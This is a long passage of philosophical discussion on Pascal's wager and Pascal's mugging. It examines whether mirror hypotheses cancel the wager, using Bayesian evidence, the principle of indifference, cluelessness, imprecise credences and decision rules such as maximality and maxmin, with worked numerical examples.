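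In another example from the post, the catastrophe is likely rather than improbable. After making 100 specific and varied predictions, all correct, a woman named Cassie predicts that her country will probably explode and kill everyone. The only way to save it is for every able-bodied adult to stamp the correct foot at the same moment. If everyone stamps the wrong foot, the country explodes at once. A politician who doesn't know which foot is correct starts a Left Foot movement. The proposal fails the test because a left stamp is as likely to destroy the country as to save it.

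This differs from Thornley's point that a person may have almost no chance of affecting a likely catastrophe. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* illustrates that problem with a stranger who asks for a wallet and offers in return to fix the coin toss that will decide whether God sends everyone to heaven or hell. In Cassie's country, a coordinated stamp is certain to matter, but the politician doesn't know in which direction.

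One commenter noticed a flaw in the left-foot example. If "probably" means between 70% and 90%, a coordinated stamp reduces the chance of death to 50%. For example, if the chance of death is 80%, doing nothing gives a 20% chance of survival and stamping left gives a 50% chance, so the Left Foot movement deserves support. Sanjay replied that they had forgotten the reasoning behind the example in the weeks since writing it.

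The commenter is right. Left and right balance exactly against each other, but neither balances against standing still unless the explosion was 50% likely to begin with.

"Ignore" is also poor advice when someone can find out more. Sanjay acknowledges that further research, such as asking Cassie about the right foot, may pass the test. If she knew the answer, asking her would raise the chance of survival from 50% to nearly 100%. The large stakes cancelled in the choice between the feet, but they are still a strong reason to ask.

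### Does the mugger's word count as evidence?

Another commenter objected that the test is too easy to fail. A man with a gun who demands a wallet might be planning to shoot only people who hand it over, but this is much less likely than his planning to shoot only people who refuse, so the victim should hand over the wallet. A critic therefore has to show that the reversed hypothesis is as likely as the original, which is much harder than thinking of a reversed hypothesis.

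Derek Shiller appears to have written the most damaging reply to the anti-mugger, since its writer mentions earlier examples of his own that match those in Shiller's *Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects* (2022). (EAs are effective altruists.) Its writer argues that the mugger and the anti-mugger must be almost exactly equal in probability, because a slight advantage for the mugger is enough to bring back the problem. The mugger probably has a slight advantage, because he has spoken and the anti-mugger hasn't. Some philosophers regard testimony as a basic source of evidence, so that a person's saying something is always some reason, perhaps a very weak one, to believe it. These philosophers may well be wrong, but nobody should be completely certain that they are. Bostrom's mugger makes a similar plea when he tells Pascal that his word must count "a little bit in favour" of his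 claim.

Even very weak testimony would be enough to save the wager. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the mugger's word is worthless and gives 1% credence to the view that it makes his claim 1% more likely. Averaged over the two views, his word makes the claim 0.01% more likely, the same margin that was enough in the worked example.

Sanjay answers that whoever invents the anti-mugger can make the reward large enough to outweigh any advantage the mugger has in probability. The condition for unequal stakes allows this. But as another commenter replied, the same trick defeats every decision based on expected value. A person about to give to an animal charity could imagine a demon who will torture everyone on earth if they give, and could make the torture as bad as necessary. The mugger can also raise his offer, which starts the bidding war that Hájek predicted between the sects. A bigger imaginary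 reward helps only if its probability falls less than proportionally, and neither side has given a reason to think it does.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, avoid the bidding war by comparing whole sets of possibilities. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a bystander asks what might happen if Pascal declines. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. The mugger misleads Pascal by mentioning only the remote rewards for paying. Hiller and Hasan argue that each of these is matched by a remote reward for refusing with the same size and probability, so Pascal can leave both sets out of his calculation.

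Hiller and Hasan don't extend this to every small probability. A single car journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel and a frivolous drive is still wrong. The mugger then poses a case in which he might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants in the next few seconds, with a negligible chance of a blow at any particular instant. Pascal steps back, because doing so makes a blow less likely at every one of those instants.

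They also reject the argument from testimony. A being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need 10 livres, whereas an ordinary swindler would. The mugger is therefore much more likely to ask for the wallet if he has no powers than if he has them. By Bayes' theorem, his request lowers the probability that he has powers.

How much this helps depends on which counter-hypothesis Pascal has in mind. If the anti-mugger is a separate, unseen person, the mugger's suspicious behaviour lowers the probability of the mugger's claim but not that of the anti-mugger, so refusing looks better. The counter-hypothesis could instead be that the mugger himself has real powers and plans to do the opposite of what he says. Both hypotheses then require the powers, so evidence against the powers lowers both probabilities by the same factor and can't make the counter-hypothesis the more probable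 one.

With Bostrom's numbers, the match would then have to be close. Pascal gives a probability of one in a quadrillion that the mugger has the powers, and one in 10 quadrillion that he has them and will keep his promise, so he gives a mugger with real powers a 10% chance of keeping his word. If the offer is 1,000 quadrillion days, refusing is better only if such a mugger has more than a 9.9% chance of rewarding refusal instead. Someone who announces a deal seems at least a little more likely to honour it than to do the exact reverse. The argument from testimony is stronger here than against the stranger in the shadows.

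The bystander in the dialogue accepts the principle. If the two sets of remote rewards didn't balance, he says, perhaps Pascal should take the offer. He claims that they do balance, on the grounds that Pascal has no reason to give either set the greater expected value.

### What a counter-wager has to establish

One way to defeat a wager with a mirror hypothesis is to show that the two sides balance to within c / H. Nobody can show this by estimating each probability separately, because no estimate of a one-in-ten-billion chance is accurate to 0.001%. The balance has to come from symmetry, meaning that everything that supports one hypothesis supports the other equally. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post gives the example of typing the letters QWERTYUIOP, which might cause vast suffering in some world outside our own, but we have no more reason to think it would cause suffering than prevent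 it. The left and right feet are another example. A single hint from Cassie would destroy this symmetry, but while it lasts, raising the stakes makes no difference and the decision depends only on the ordinary cost.

A critic can instead argue that the mirror outweighs the original, either because it is more probable or because it involves more harm without being correspondingly less probable. This argument doesn't require the two to balance exactly, but it commits the critic to a wager of their own. In the worked example, if the mirror is 0.01% more likely than the original, a person should be willing to accept a loss of up to 11 units to avoid the action, and far more if the stakes rise. A critic who objected to letting improbable hypotheses determine decisions would still be letting one do so. Like the wager's defender, the critic also needs evidence that favours their chosen hypothesis.

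The remaining option is to deny that anyone can compare the two probabilities. Duncan does so because he doubts that people can detect even a 0.001% difference between the probability of a god who favours Christians and that of one who favours sceptics. He concludes that the wager supports neither belief nor unbelief. This result is weaker than a tie, in which the worldly disadvantages of religion would be enough to make unbelief the better choice.

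## What makes one hypothesis more credible than its mirror?

Duncan reached that verdict only after weighing the evidence for each god. Other philosophers have weighed it too, and defenders of Pascal's wager generally think it favors the God of tradition. They need only a slight evidential asymmetry, meaning a difference in evidence that makes one hypothesis more probable than the opposing one.

Bayes' theorem shows where such a difference could come from. Let p be the probability of the original hypothesis, q the probability of its mirror, and E a piece of evidence. Then:

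(p / q after learning E) = (p / q before) × (probability of E if the original is true / probability of E if the mirror is true)

A defender can argue that the starting ratio is above 1, perhaps because the traditional God is the simpler hypothesis, or that some piece of evidence is more likely if he exists than if his mirror does. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases does not change the ratio. For example, the amount of suffering in the world may count heavily against a kind god who rewards belief, but if it counts just as heavily against a kind god who rewards doubt, it does not affect the comparison between them.

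### Testimony

Many people have reported dealings with a god who wants belief, and some of their reports became scripture, but nobody has produced a scripture for a god who prefers sceptics. George Schlesinger, who defended the wager with William Lycan in 1989, counted testimony among the reasons for favouring the traditional God.

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, the philosopher Paul Saka raises a dilemma for another of Schlesinger's reasons, the principle that everything has a sufficient explanation. People who accept a version strong enough to support theism are probably theists already and have no use for the wager, while people who reject it won't think it makes theism any likelier. Saka thinks the appeal to testimony faces a similar challenge. Presumably, those who trust the scriptures already believe, and those who distrust them learn nothing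 from them.

The dilemma leaves out people who think scripture is far too weak as evidence to justify belief, but still slightly better than nothing. Pascal's argument suits exactly these people.

Duncan describes himself as roughly such a reader. He lists reasons to distrust the New Testament: the Gospels contradict one another in places, people who had not witnessed the events wrote them down decades later, and the church chose which texts to include and rejected other gospels. He also cites Hume's argument against believing reports of miracles and notes that rival scriptures report miracles of their own. He concludes that the scriptures are at best extremely weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians.

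Bayes' theorem suggests a further reason to think scriptures are weak evidence. People would probably have written scriptures promising heaven to believers even if the real god preferred sceptics, since founding a religion doesn't require a god's help. But even weak evidence can matter when the margin is small. Suppose such scriptures were certain to appear if the Christian-favouring god existed and 95% likely to appear if the sceptic-favouring one did. Their existence would raise the ratio p / q by about 5%, which is thousands of times the 0.001% margin that decided the earlier wager with stakes of 10¹⁵. So a critic cannot dismiss testimony just by showing that it is weak, but needs evidence on the other side, as Duncan accepts.

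### Simplicity

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same observations, and they tend to prefer the simplest. According to Bradley Armour-Garb's *Betting on God* (1999), Lycan and Schlesinger treated the choice among gods as a problem of this kind and tried to solve it with the methods of empirical science.

A preference for simpler hypotheses counts against some gods. Pasternack uses the example of a god who admits to heaven only people who wear purple slippers indoors. A description of this god has to include the slippers, the colour and the rule about being indoors, and every added condition is one more thing that could be false.

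Armour-Garb argues that simplicity doesn't solve the many-gods problem, though he thinks something else does. "A god who saves believers" and "a god who does not save believers but saves everyone else" are about equally detailed, and the small difference in length depends on the choice of words. Under Solomonoff induction, one extra binary digit in the program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. If the mirror needed one extra digit to express "not", it would be half as probable as the original, and the wager would easily succeed. But in a programming language that had a basic term for unbelievers and defined believers as everyone else, the original would need the extra digit. A person shouldn't base a lifelong commitment on a difference that depends on the programming language and not on the gods themselves.

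### Tradition and "genuine" options

Jeff Jordan proposed leaving some gods out of the calculation. As Pasternack explains his reasoning, people tossing a coin rightly ignore the possibility that it will land on its edge or hang in the air. Jordan thinks they may likewise ignore gods that no living tradition supports, because generations of people as capable as ourselves have never examined them. He calls such gods "maximally implausible". William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher, makes a similar argument in a reply titled *Pascal's Wager the Many Gods Objection*. He says the chance of Odin or Zeus being the true God is so negligible that people can safely ignore it.

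Saka's article *Pascal's wager and the many gods objection* (2001) criticises Jordan on epistemological and anthropological grounds. The epistemological reply is that an untraditional god remains possible, and someone who admits a possibility can't drop it from a calculation with enormous stakes merely because it is unlikely. Ignoring the chance that a coin will land on its edge is harmless when little depends on it, but foolish for someone who would die if it did. The same reply works against Craig. If Odin is too improbable to count, an atheist may say the same of Pascal's God, and the argument then has to begin with how improbable each of them is.

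Defenders of the wager often say that only "genuine options" belong in the calculation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they never clearly define the phrase, and considers three readings. A genuine option might be a belief that a person could succeed in adopting, but it is doubtful that this matters to the wager. It might be one that doesn't strike the person as bizarre, but excluding beliefs on that basis is hard to distinguish from prejudice. Or it might be one with enough evidence behind it, but then the evidence is the reason to include it, and the word "genuine" adds nothing.

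Those who make the anthropological reply accept Jordan's restriction and look for rivals among the world's living traditions. Saka describes an atheistic form of Buddhism in which people reach nirvana by clearing their minds, so anyone whose mind is full of thoughts and desires, including belief in God, will not reach it. This rival has a long history and rewards people for not doing what Pascal recommends. Some defenders answer that the wager worked for Pascal's own readers, who had only Catholicism and unbelief to choose between. In his encyclopedia article, Saka replies that the French had learned of Islam through the Crusades, of Greek and Roman religion through the Renaissance, and of Protestantism through several wars.

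Pasternack, who wants to rescue the wager, also rejects the appeal to tradition. He distinguishes people who reason equally well from people who also have the same knowledge. Thomas Aquinas and Isaac Newton may have been equally able, but Newton lived after Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo. For centuries able people believed that demons spread disease, so a tradition's age gives little support to its claims. Jordan's rule also implies, awkwardly, that the first Christians and the first Muslims should have rejected their own religions as maximally implausible, because they had no tradition behind them.

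### Gods that don't fit the decision table

Pasternack tries to exclude invented gods without relying on tradition. He argues that anyone who uses a decision table has already accepted certain assumptions, and that many invented gods conflict with them.

One assumption behind the table is that each choice has a stable result. The Norse trickster Loki might reward one follower and turn away the next on a whim, so nobody can fill in his column. Another is that the choice affects the result, but if a god saves everyone, a person gains nothing by betting on him. A third is that the person using the table can reason reliably. Pasternack imagines a deceiving god who rewards his followers but interferes with everybody's arithmetic. Anyone who accepted this god would have to distrust the calculation that led to him.

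The purple slippers case is harder to dismiss. If wearing them is the most important duty, then people's sense of what is valuable is badly wrong, and they can't trust it to judge the promised rewards. If wearing them is as trivial as it looks, then a universe that rewards it is unjust. Pasternack answers this second possibility with Immanuel Kant's argument that practical reasoning presupposes a world in which happiness finally goes to those who deserve it. Pasternack admits that this step depends on Kant's being right or nearly right.

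Pasternack applies the same reasoning to a god who forbids wagering. Wagering on that god breaks the god's own rule, so Pasternack concludes that a sincere wagerer can't choose that god.

This conclusion doesn't protect Pascal. The columns of the table list ways the world might be, and a god can exist whether or not anyone can coherently bet on him. The "Professor's God" in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is close to the gods that Stephen and Oppy described: he rewards humble sceptics and punishes those who adopt theism out of self-interest. Someone who thinks he might exist has a reason to stop wagering, and it is coherent to give up a strategy because it may be punished. This god is also consistent, deceives no one, and rewards something that many people regard as a virtue. So Pasternack's constraints remove many arbitrary gods but leave the one that the critic most needs. Pasternack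 says that his rebuttal is incomplete, and claims only that critics must now test the gods they invent instead of just listing them.

### How probable the mirror has to be

In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers include almost any hypothesis in the decision table and use credences to choose between the options. They assume that a person in heaven or hell experiences a finite amount of happiness or misery in each period. They multiply that amount by the credence in the corresponding worldview, add up the results over longer and longer times, and find the ratio the totals approach.

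Their example is Peter, who gives atheism a credence of 50%, universalism (the view that everyone goes to heaven) 20%, a worldview loosely based on Plato 10% and Buddhism 10%. Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam get 3% each, and Christianity gets 1%. Over a single lifetime, atheism scores best. As the time considered grows, worldviews with a limited afterlife stop mattering, including Buddhism, whose afterlife lasts 100 trillion years in Peter's table. In the limit, becoming a Muslim scores 5, becoming a Mormon or a Hindu 4, becoming a Christian 3, and everything else 2. Islam comes first because, in this simplified table, no other exclusive religion with an endless afterlife has a higher credence, and the punishments in Mormonism and Hinduism are milder.

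Jackson and Rogers then consider "Atheism+", which they take from Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober. On this hypothesis, undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers accept that its probability is above zero, but say that it supports atheism only for people whose credence in it is high enough.

In Peter's example, a Muslim gains 10 units in each period if Islam is true and an atheist loses 20, a difference of 30. Suppose that if Atheism+ is true, the atheist gains 10 and the Muslim loses 20. Atheism then becomes a better bet than Islam for Peter only if his credence in Atheism+ exceeds his 3% credence in Islam. Jackson and Rogers expect most people to find Atheism+ less credible than some other worldview with an infinite afterlife. They are probably right about most people's credences, but they offer no evidence that those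 credences are reasonable, and their method can't supply any.

A critic could keep adding gods, each rewarding something different. Jackson and Rogers reply that every decision has infinitely many possible circumstances, and nobody could decide anything without leaving most of them out. This is true, but the circumstances we omit from everyday decisions are both unlikely and limited in their effects. A god who offers an infinite reward may be just as unlikely, but the reward has no limit. Leaving him out is safe if other omitted gods balance him, and someone has to argue that they do.

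### Does God's silence favour the sceptic?

In *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012), the philosopher Amanda Askell weighs the evidence for and against a god who shuns belief. As evidence for such a god, she suggests that God's existence is far from obvious and that God made people able to base their beliefs on evidence. As evidence against, she points out that God also made people able to calculate expected utility, and that history contains a great deal of testimony for gods who love belief. She suspects that the evidence against is stronger. She asks anyone who thinks God is equally likely to reward belief and unbelief what evidence could support such a perfect symmetry.

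The two points about human abilities seem to cancel out, since a creature that reasons well can weigh evidence and calculate expected utility, whichever god made it. That leaves God's silence and human testimony, from which Duncan draws a different conclusion.

Duncan first argues that a perfect god would not send unbelievers to hell, because no finite person deserves infinite torment, least of all for an innocent belief. He thinks annihilating them would also be wrong. Philip Quinn had argued that it wouldn't be, because nobody deserves an infinite reward either, so salvation is a gift, and a person who doesn't receive a gift can't complain of injustice. Duncan answers with the example of a teacher who hands out Halloween sweets. The pupils have done nothing to earn them, and the teacher could have given none. But if she gives sweets to everyone except a child whose red hair she dislikes,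 she has wronged that child.

If a morally perfect god could never save only believers, then a morally perfect god who does so is impossible and has a probability of zero. Duncan doesn't assign zero, because a person's credence has to reflect their evidence, and a good argument can still contain a mistake. Similarly, if Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is true, it could not have been false, but nobody should be completely certain of it without a proof. Duncan thinks nobody should give a god who saves only Christians a probability above a small fraction of 1%. The same limit applies to a god who saves only sceptics.

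So far the moral argument has lowered both probabilities without favouring either. Duncan then points out that Pascal offers his wager to people who lack sufficient evidence for God, and such people respect the evidence only if they withhold belief. He thinks a perfect god would not give people too little evidence for Christianity and then save only Christians. He also thinks a perfect god would not give too little evidence for his own existence and then save only those who responded to it honestly, but he finds this second idea less absurd. The sceptic-favouring god therefore gains some plausibility, which may offset the scriptural support for the god who saves only Christians.

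Made-up figures show how Askell and Duncan can disagree while looking at the same facts. Suppose the two gods start out equally likely, and the scriptures are 1.5 times as likely to exist under a god who rewards belief as under one who rewards honest doubt. If the lack of clear evidence is twice as likely under the god who rewards honest doubt, p / q is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, which favours the sceptic. If the lack of clear evidence is 1.2 times as likely under that god, p / q is 1.25, which favours the believer. Neither philosopher gives a way of choosing between 2 and 1.2 for this figure.

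Duncan explains the impasse partly by saying that both probabilities are tiny, so any difference between them must be tinier still. That part is unconvincing, because small probabilities are easy to compare when the evidence for them is of the same kind. Someone with two tickets in a lottery of ten million knows they have twice the chance of someone with one, although the difference is one in ten million. The two gods are hard to compare because old documents support one and a moral argument supports the other, and there is no common scale for these two kinds of evidence.

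Duncan also considers gods who are not morally perfect. The moral argument then gives the sceptic-favouring god no advantage, but Duncan thinks scripture no longer supports the Christian-favouring god either, because the Bible doesn't describe a flawed deity. This inference seems hasty. A report can be wrong about someone's character and right about what he rewards, so scripture could still be slight evidence for a flawed god who favours Christians. Duncan's case is stronger when God is assumed to be perfect and the evidence is poor. He can then argue that the wager's defenders are inconsistent, because excluding unbelievers would make moral sense only if God had given sufficient evidence, and the wager starts by assuming that he hasn't.

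### Testing a mirror hypothesis

These disputes suggest four questions to ask about any mirror hypothesis. Does it describe a mechanism? Does it have a track record? Did someone propose it because of evidence, or invent it to cancel the wager? Would we observe anything different if it were true?

Suppose a doctor offers a dying patient an experimental drug. One critic warns that the drug could cause a fatal allergic reaction, and another that an invisible spirit might kill people who take medicine. Both warnings mirror the hypothesis that the drug could save the patient, but only the allergy deserves much of the patient's attention.

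The allergy has a mechanism, and doctors know that each step in it can happen. The critic could add detail about the spirit's motives and habits, but detail is not a mechanism, and each addition would make the story less probable because the story is true only if all of its details are. A motive helps Duncan's sceptic-favouring god more than it would help the spirit, because respect for honest reasoning is familiar and fits what people usually mean by a good god, an advantage that Martin's perverse master lacks.

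Doctors can also count how often similar drugs have caused reactions, but no one can do this for the afterlife. Tradition is a poor substitute, because centuries of examination make a claim more credible only if the examiners could have discovered that it was false. People who studied disease eventually found that demons did not cause it, but theologians have had no comparable way to check who goes to heaven.

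Whether somebody invented a hypothesis matters because the fact that it was proposed can be evidence for it. If patients in a trial developed rashes and a doctor then suspected an allergy, the danger partly caused the suspicion, which would have been less likely had the drug been safe. The critic would have thought of the spirit whatever the facts were, so hearing about it gives the patient no new reason to believe in it. An invention can still turn out to be true, and evidence for it may appear later, as Pasternack's point about first-generation believers implies. The original hypothesis needs the same scrutiny. Bostrom's mugger had a reason to invent his powers, so he, like his opponents, needs to explain where his hypothesis came from.

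If the drug causes allergic reactions, a small test dose should sometimes produce a rash. The spirit, as described, makes no difference to anything until the patient dies. Of the four questions, this one is closest to Bayes' theorem, because evidence changes the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities only when it is more likely under one than under the other. Purely invented mirrors are so hard to refute because their inventors have made sure that no observation could count against them, which also means that none could count for them.

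### Why a possible god is not an equal one

An invented hypothesis keeps some probability because it isn't a contradiction and could be true by luck. But probabilities above zero range from near certainty to one chance in a number too long to write down. Two hypotheses can both have some probability without being equally probable, just as two people can both have some money without being equally rich.

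Inventing more hypotheses doesn't raise their total probability either, so it doesn't strengthen a critic's case. Pasternack points out that the slipper god could demand purple of one exact wavelength, which allows for endless slipper gods, each demanding a slightly different shade. Their combined probability can't exceed the probability that some god cares about purple slippers. If a person gives that 1 in a billion and divides it evenly among a thousand shades, each god gets 1 in a trillion.

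Invented gods also have mirrors. If a critic proposes a god who saves only sceptics, for no stated reason, a defender can propose another who saves only believers, also for no stated reason, and whom nobody has ever written about. Nothing favours either god over the other, so they may well cancel. This is the best available answer to Askell's question about what could support a symmetry, but it supports one only between the two inventions. The God of scripture is still in the table, with whatever slight support the scriptures give him. To match him, a critic has to do as Duncan did and find a reason to think that God might prefer an honest sceptic.

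## What if the evidence cannot tell us which hypothesis is likelier?

Duncan offered such a reason but could not say whether it outweighs the scriptures. Being unable to say which of the two gods is likelier is different from knowing that they are equally likely, so a critic cannot conclude on this basis that the wager cancels.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) repeats an example from the philosopher James Joyce. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every biased coin is matched by one with the opposite bias. Nobody knows the chosen coin's bias, but because the biases in the urn balance, the probability of each side is exactly ½. Suppose instead that the coin comes from a workshop that makes biased coins to order, and nobody knows what its customers ask for. The bias is again unknown, but nothing shows that the possible biases balance, so ½ would only be a guess.

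### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference would make ½ the right answer for both coins. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), states that a person who has no more reason to believe one of several mutually exclusive claims than another must give each the same credence. The principle therefore assigns precise probabilities even when evidence is lacking.

The probabilities that the principle of indifference assigns depend on how we divide the possibilities. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all we know is that each book has a cover of a single colour. The book is either red or not red, and we have no evidence for either, so the principle gives red a probability of ½. But if we list ten possible colours instead, with no evidence favouring any of them, red gets 1/10. With twenty colours it gets 1/20, although we have learned nothing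 new.

The lower figures look like evidence against red, because someone who had counted the books and found that one in ten was red would also have a credence of 1/10. The philosopher John Norton has complained that Bayesian methods confuse neutral evidence with disconfirming evidence in this way. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) proposes avoiding the confusion by dropping the requirement that a credence be a single number.

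A critic of a wager faces the same difficulty. If the possibilities are "the action does great good" and "the action does great harm", indifference makes them equally likely, and the expected good and harm cancel out. If the critic lists two ways of doing harm and one way of doing good, harm becomes twice as likely as good. A defender could make good likelier by listing more ways of doing good. So a critic who says there is no reason to favour either side must also explain why the possibilities should be divided as they propose.

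Many philosophers have abandoned the principle of indifference because of this problem. Roger White argued in 2010 that the fault may lie in how readily people declare their evidence symmetrical rather than in the principle. Greaves thinks some restricted version must be true, even if nobody yet knows how to state it. Doctors interpreting medical trials, for example, usually start from a "flat" prior that favours no result, which is a form of indifference. Elinor Mason goes further in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), arguing that we cannot defend the principle independently, but that without it we cannot reason about what to do.

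### When unknown effects cancel

James Lenman rejected the principle in an attack on consequentialism, the view that an action's rightness depends on its consequences. In a 2000 paper, he pointed out that an action's effects continue indefinitely and that we can foresee very few of them. Mogensen illustrates the problem with the story of Johann Kühberger, who is said to have saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. Lenman concluded that consequentialism cannot guide us. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a later essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, replies that high stakes nobody can see do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

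Greaves accepts that the actual effects of an action do not cancel. Helping an old woman across the road delays several strangers by a few seconds, which changes which children they later conceive and therefore everything those children do. The mathematics of random walks suggests that the good and bad effects do not even out over time. If each effect adds or subtracts 1 unit with equal probability, the expected distance of the total from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects it is about 80 units, far more than the good done at the crossing.

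The effects can still cancel in expected value. Helping the woman might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would do so, through the same kinds of steps. Greaves thinks we should clearly give such exact counterparts equal credence. She calls these cases "simple" cluelessness and argues that they are harmless, because the unknown effects add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping.

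### When reasons on both sides resist weighing

We face "complex" cluelessness when we have reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better, reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves uses the example of donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Mogensen compares that charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. He cites estimates that the malaria charity saves a young child's life for about $4,500, while a wish costs about $7,500 on average.

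The malaria charity looks far better if we count only direct effects, but its indirect effects are uncertain. Children who survive may later have children of their own, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Some studies find that lower birth rates offset the lives saved, while others find only a partial offset. A larger population could strain natural resources, or it could produce more inventions. Private donations might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. Mogensen adds that long-run effects probably determine which charity is better. He cites Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, even a tiny effect on extinction risk could outweigh the direct benefit to a child.

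The case for thinking the world overpopulated relies on different evidence from the case for thinking it underpopulated, so the two are not counterparts in the way the two dictator stories are. Greaves says no plausible principle requires us to give a claim and its denial equal credence whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

Duncan's two gods are a complex case, with scripture supporting one and a moral argument supporting the other, while two invented gods with opposite preferences are a simple case. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. Even if it holds, a case can easily move between the two. For example, the mugger and the anti-mugger no longer look like exact counterparts once we ask whether the mugger's word counts as evidence.

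### A range of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a range of probabilities that a person holds instead of a single number when the evidence is poor. Formally, it is a set of probability functions, each assigning a precise probability to every claim under consideration. The person treats all the functions as compatible with the evidence and doesn't choose among them.

Suppose an action always sacrifices 1 unit of good. It also does H units of good if a favourable hypothesis is true and H units of harm if a mirror hypothesis is true. The favourable hypothesis has a probability of 10%, and the evidence shows only that the mirror hypothesis is between half and twice as likely as the favourable one, so its probability q lies between 5% and 20%. The expected value of the action is 0.1 × H − q × H − 1.

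| Probability of the mirror | Expected value if H = 50 | Expected value if H = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (half as likely) | 1.5 | 249 |
| 10% (equally likely) | −1 | −1 |
| 20% (twice as likely) | −6 | −501 |

With the larger stakes, the expected value ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive. Raising the stakes further would widen that range in both directions.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) use invented numbers to give the charity comparison the same structure. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 units and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if the world depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't. Depletion has a probability of 30% if the donor grants a wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets. The expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets. The nets are better only if the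 probability of depletion after buying them is below 36%.

### Cancelled, or left without a verdict?

A small payment can break an exact tie. Suppose a sponsor offers 2 units to anyone who takes the action in the table with stakes of 5,000. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the action's expected value rises from −1 to 1, and a person should now take it. But if the person has only the range from 5% to 20%, the payment doesn't settle whether to take the action, because the expected value still runs from −499 to 251.

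Showing that the evidence is too poor to compare the hypotheses does not cancel the wager. If the hypotheses cancelled out, the ordinary disadvantages of acting would decide the matter, and the person should refuse. If the comparison is indeterminate, the defender can no longer claim that the person must act, but the critic hasn't shown that the person must refuse. Mogensen similarly distinguishes indifference, which requires two actions to have equal expected value on every probability function in the set, from indeterminate preference.

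Imprecision alone doesn't block a wager either. If the mirror is somewhere between a hundredth and half as likely as the favourable hypothesis, an action with stakes of 5,000 has an expected value between 249 and 494. A person should take it even though they can't estimate the mirror's probability to within a factor of ten. The imprecision matters only if the range includes probabilities on both sides of the break-even point. When the stakes are very large, that point is close to equal probability, so a defender of the wager needs evidence good enough to rule out equal probabilities.

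### What different decision rules recommend

Maximising expected value gives no guidance when the range of reasonable probabilities crosses the break-even point, because there is no single expected value to maximise. One replacement is the maximality rule, under which a person should prefer one action to another only if the first has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. In the original example neither acting nor refusing meets this condition, so both are permissible. Mogensen considers the rule too plausible to rule out, though he doesn't insist that it is correct. He concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish. He admits that he can't prove the range is wide enough for this, and that he is inclined to think the usual rankings of charities are right.

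Adam Elga devised a problem case for such permissive rules. Suppose someone's credence in a claim runs from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers a bet that pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, then a second bet with the payments reversed. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But each bet has a positive expected value at some credences in the range and a negative one at others, so maximality permits a person to refuse both bets in turn and miss the guaranteed $5.

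Under a more cautious rule, maxmin, the person chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest. With stakes of 5,000, the expected value of acting could be as low as −501 and that of refusing is always 0, so under maxmin the person should refuse. Mogensen thinks such pessimism might be rationally permissible but surely isn't required.

Maxmin also gives different answers for different kinds of mirror. Under Duncan's sceptic-favouring god, acting is harmful because it forfeits the reward for refusing. If that reward is worth 5,000 units, acting is worth 499 at every probability in the range, while refusing is worth between 250 and 1,000. Refusing now has the lower minimum, so maxmin recommends acting, even though the difference between acting and refusing still runs from −501 to 249, as before. People who use maxmin therefore need to know what happens if they refuse, which the leverage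 formula leaves out by setting inaction at zero.

With more than two options, the rule Mogensen calls "liberal" can give different results from maximality. It permits an action only if the action is best on at least one probability function in the set. He considers someone who worries that saving children will cause harmful population growth. The probabilities that make this worry serious enough to favour Make-A-Wish over bed nets may favour family planning over both. If every worry serious enough to favour Make-A-Wish over bed nets also favours some third option over both, the liberal rule forbids donating to Make-A-Wish, although maximality may still permit it. Likewise, a mirror hypothesis about how an action would do harm can be a reason to prevent that harm directly, and so a reason against doing nothing.

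Greaves considers a strict rule that forbids an action if any alternative beats it on at least one probability function. Under this rule, both acting and refusing would be wrong. She thinks it is more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether either is permissible, because this might explain why such choices feel uncomfortable when an equally arbitrary choice between two equal piles of hay does not. But she also points out that decisions about having children or giving up caffeine have the same structure as her charity example, and most people make them without much distress.

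### The case for a best guess

People still have to decide, and the simplest advice is to settle on the most reasonable probability and maximise expected value with it. Greaves allows that this may be the correct response. In the online discussion *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one critic says that a forecaster who gives a probability of 10% to 40% should have combined the analysis into one number or explained the conditions under which each end applies. A reader with no opinion about those conditions could weight the two ends equally and use 25%.

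The same method gives two answers in the example with stakes of 5,000. Averaging 5% and 20% puts the mirror at 12.5%, which makes the action worth −126. But the evidence could also be described as showing that the favourable hypothesis is between half and twice as likely as the mirror. Averaging those ratios makes it 1.25 times as likely, which puts the mirror at 8% and makes the action worth 99. Both calculations weight the ends of the range equally, but the first favours refusing and the second favours acting, so the problem with the coloured books arises here too.

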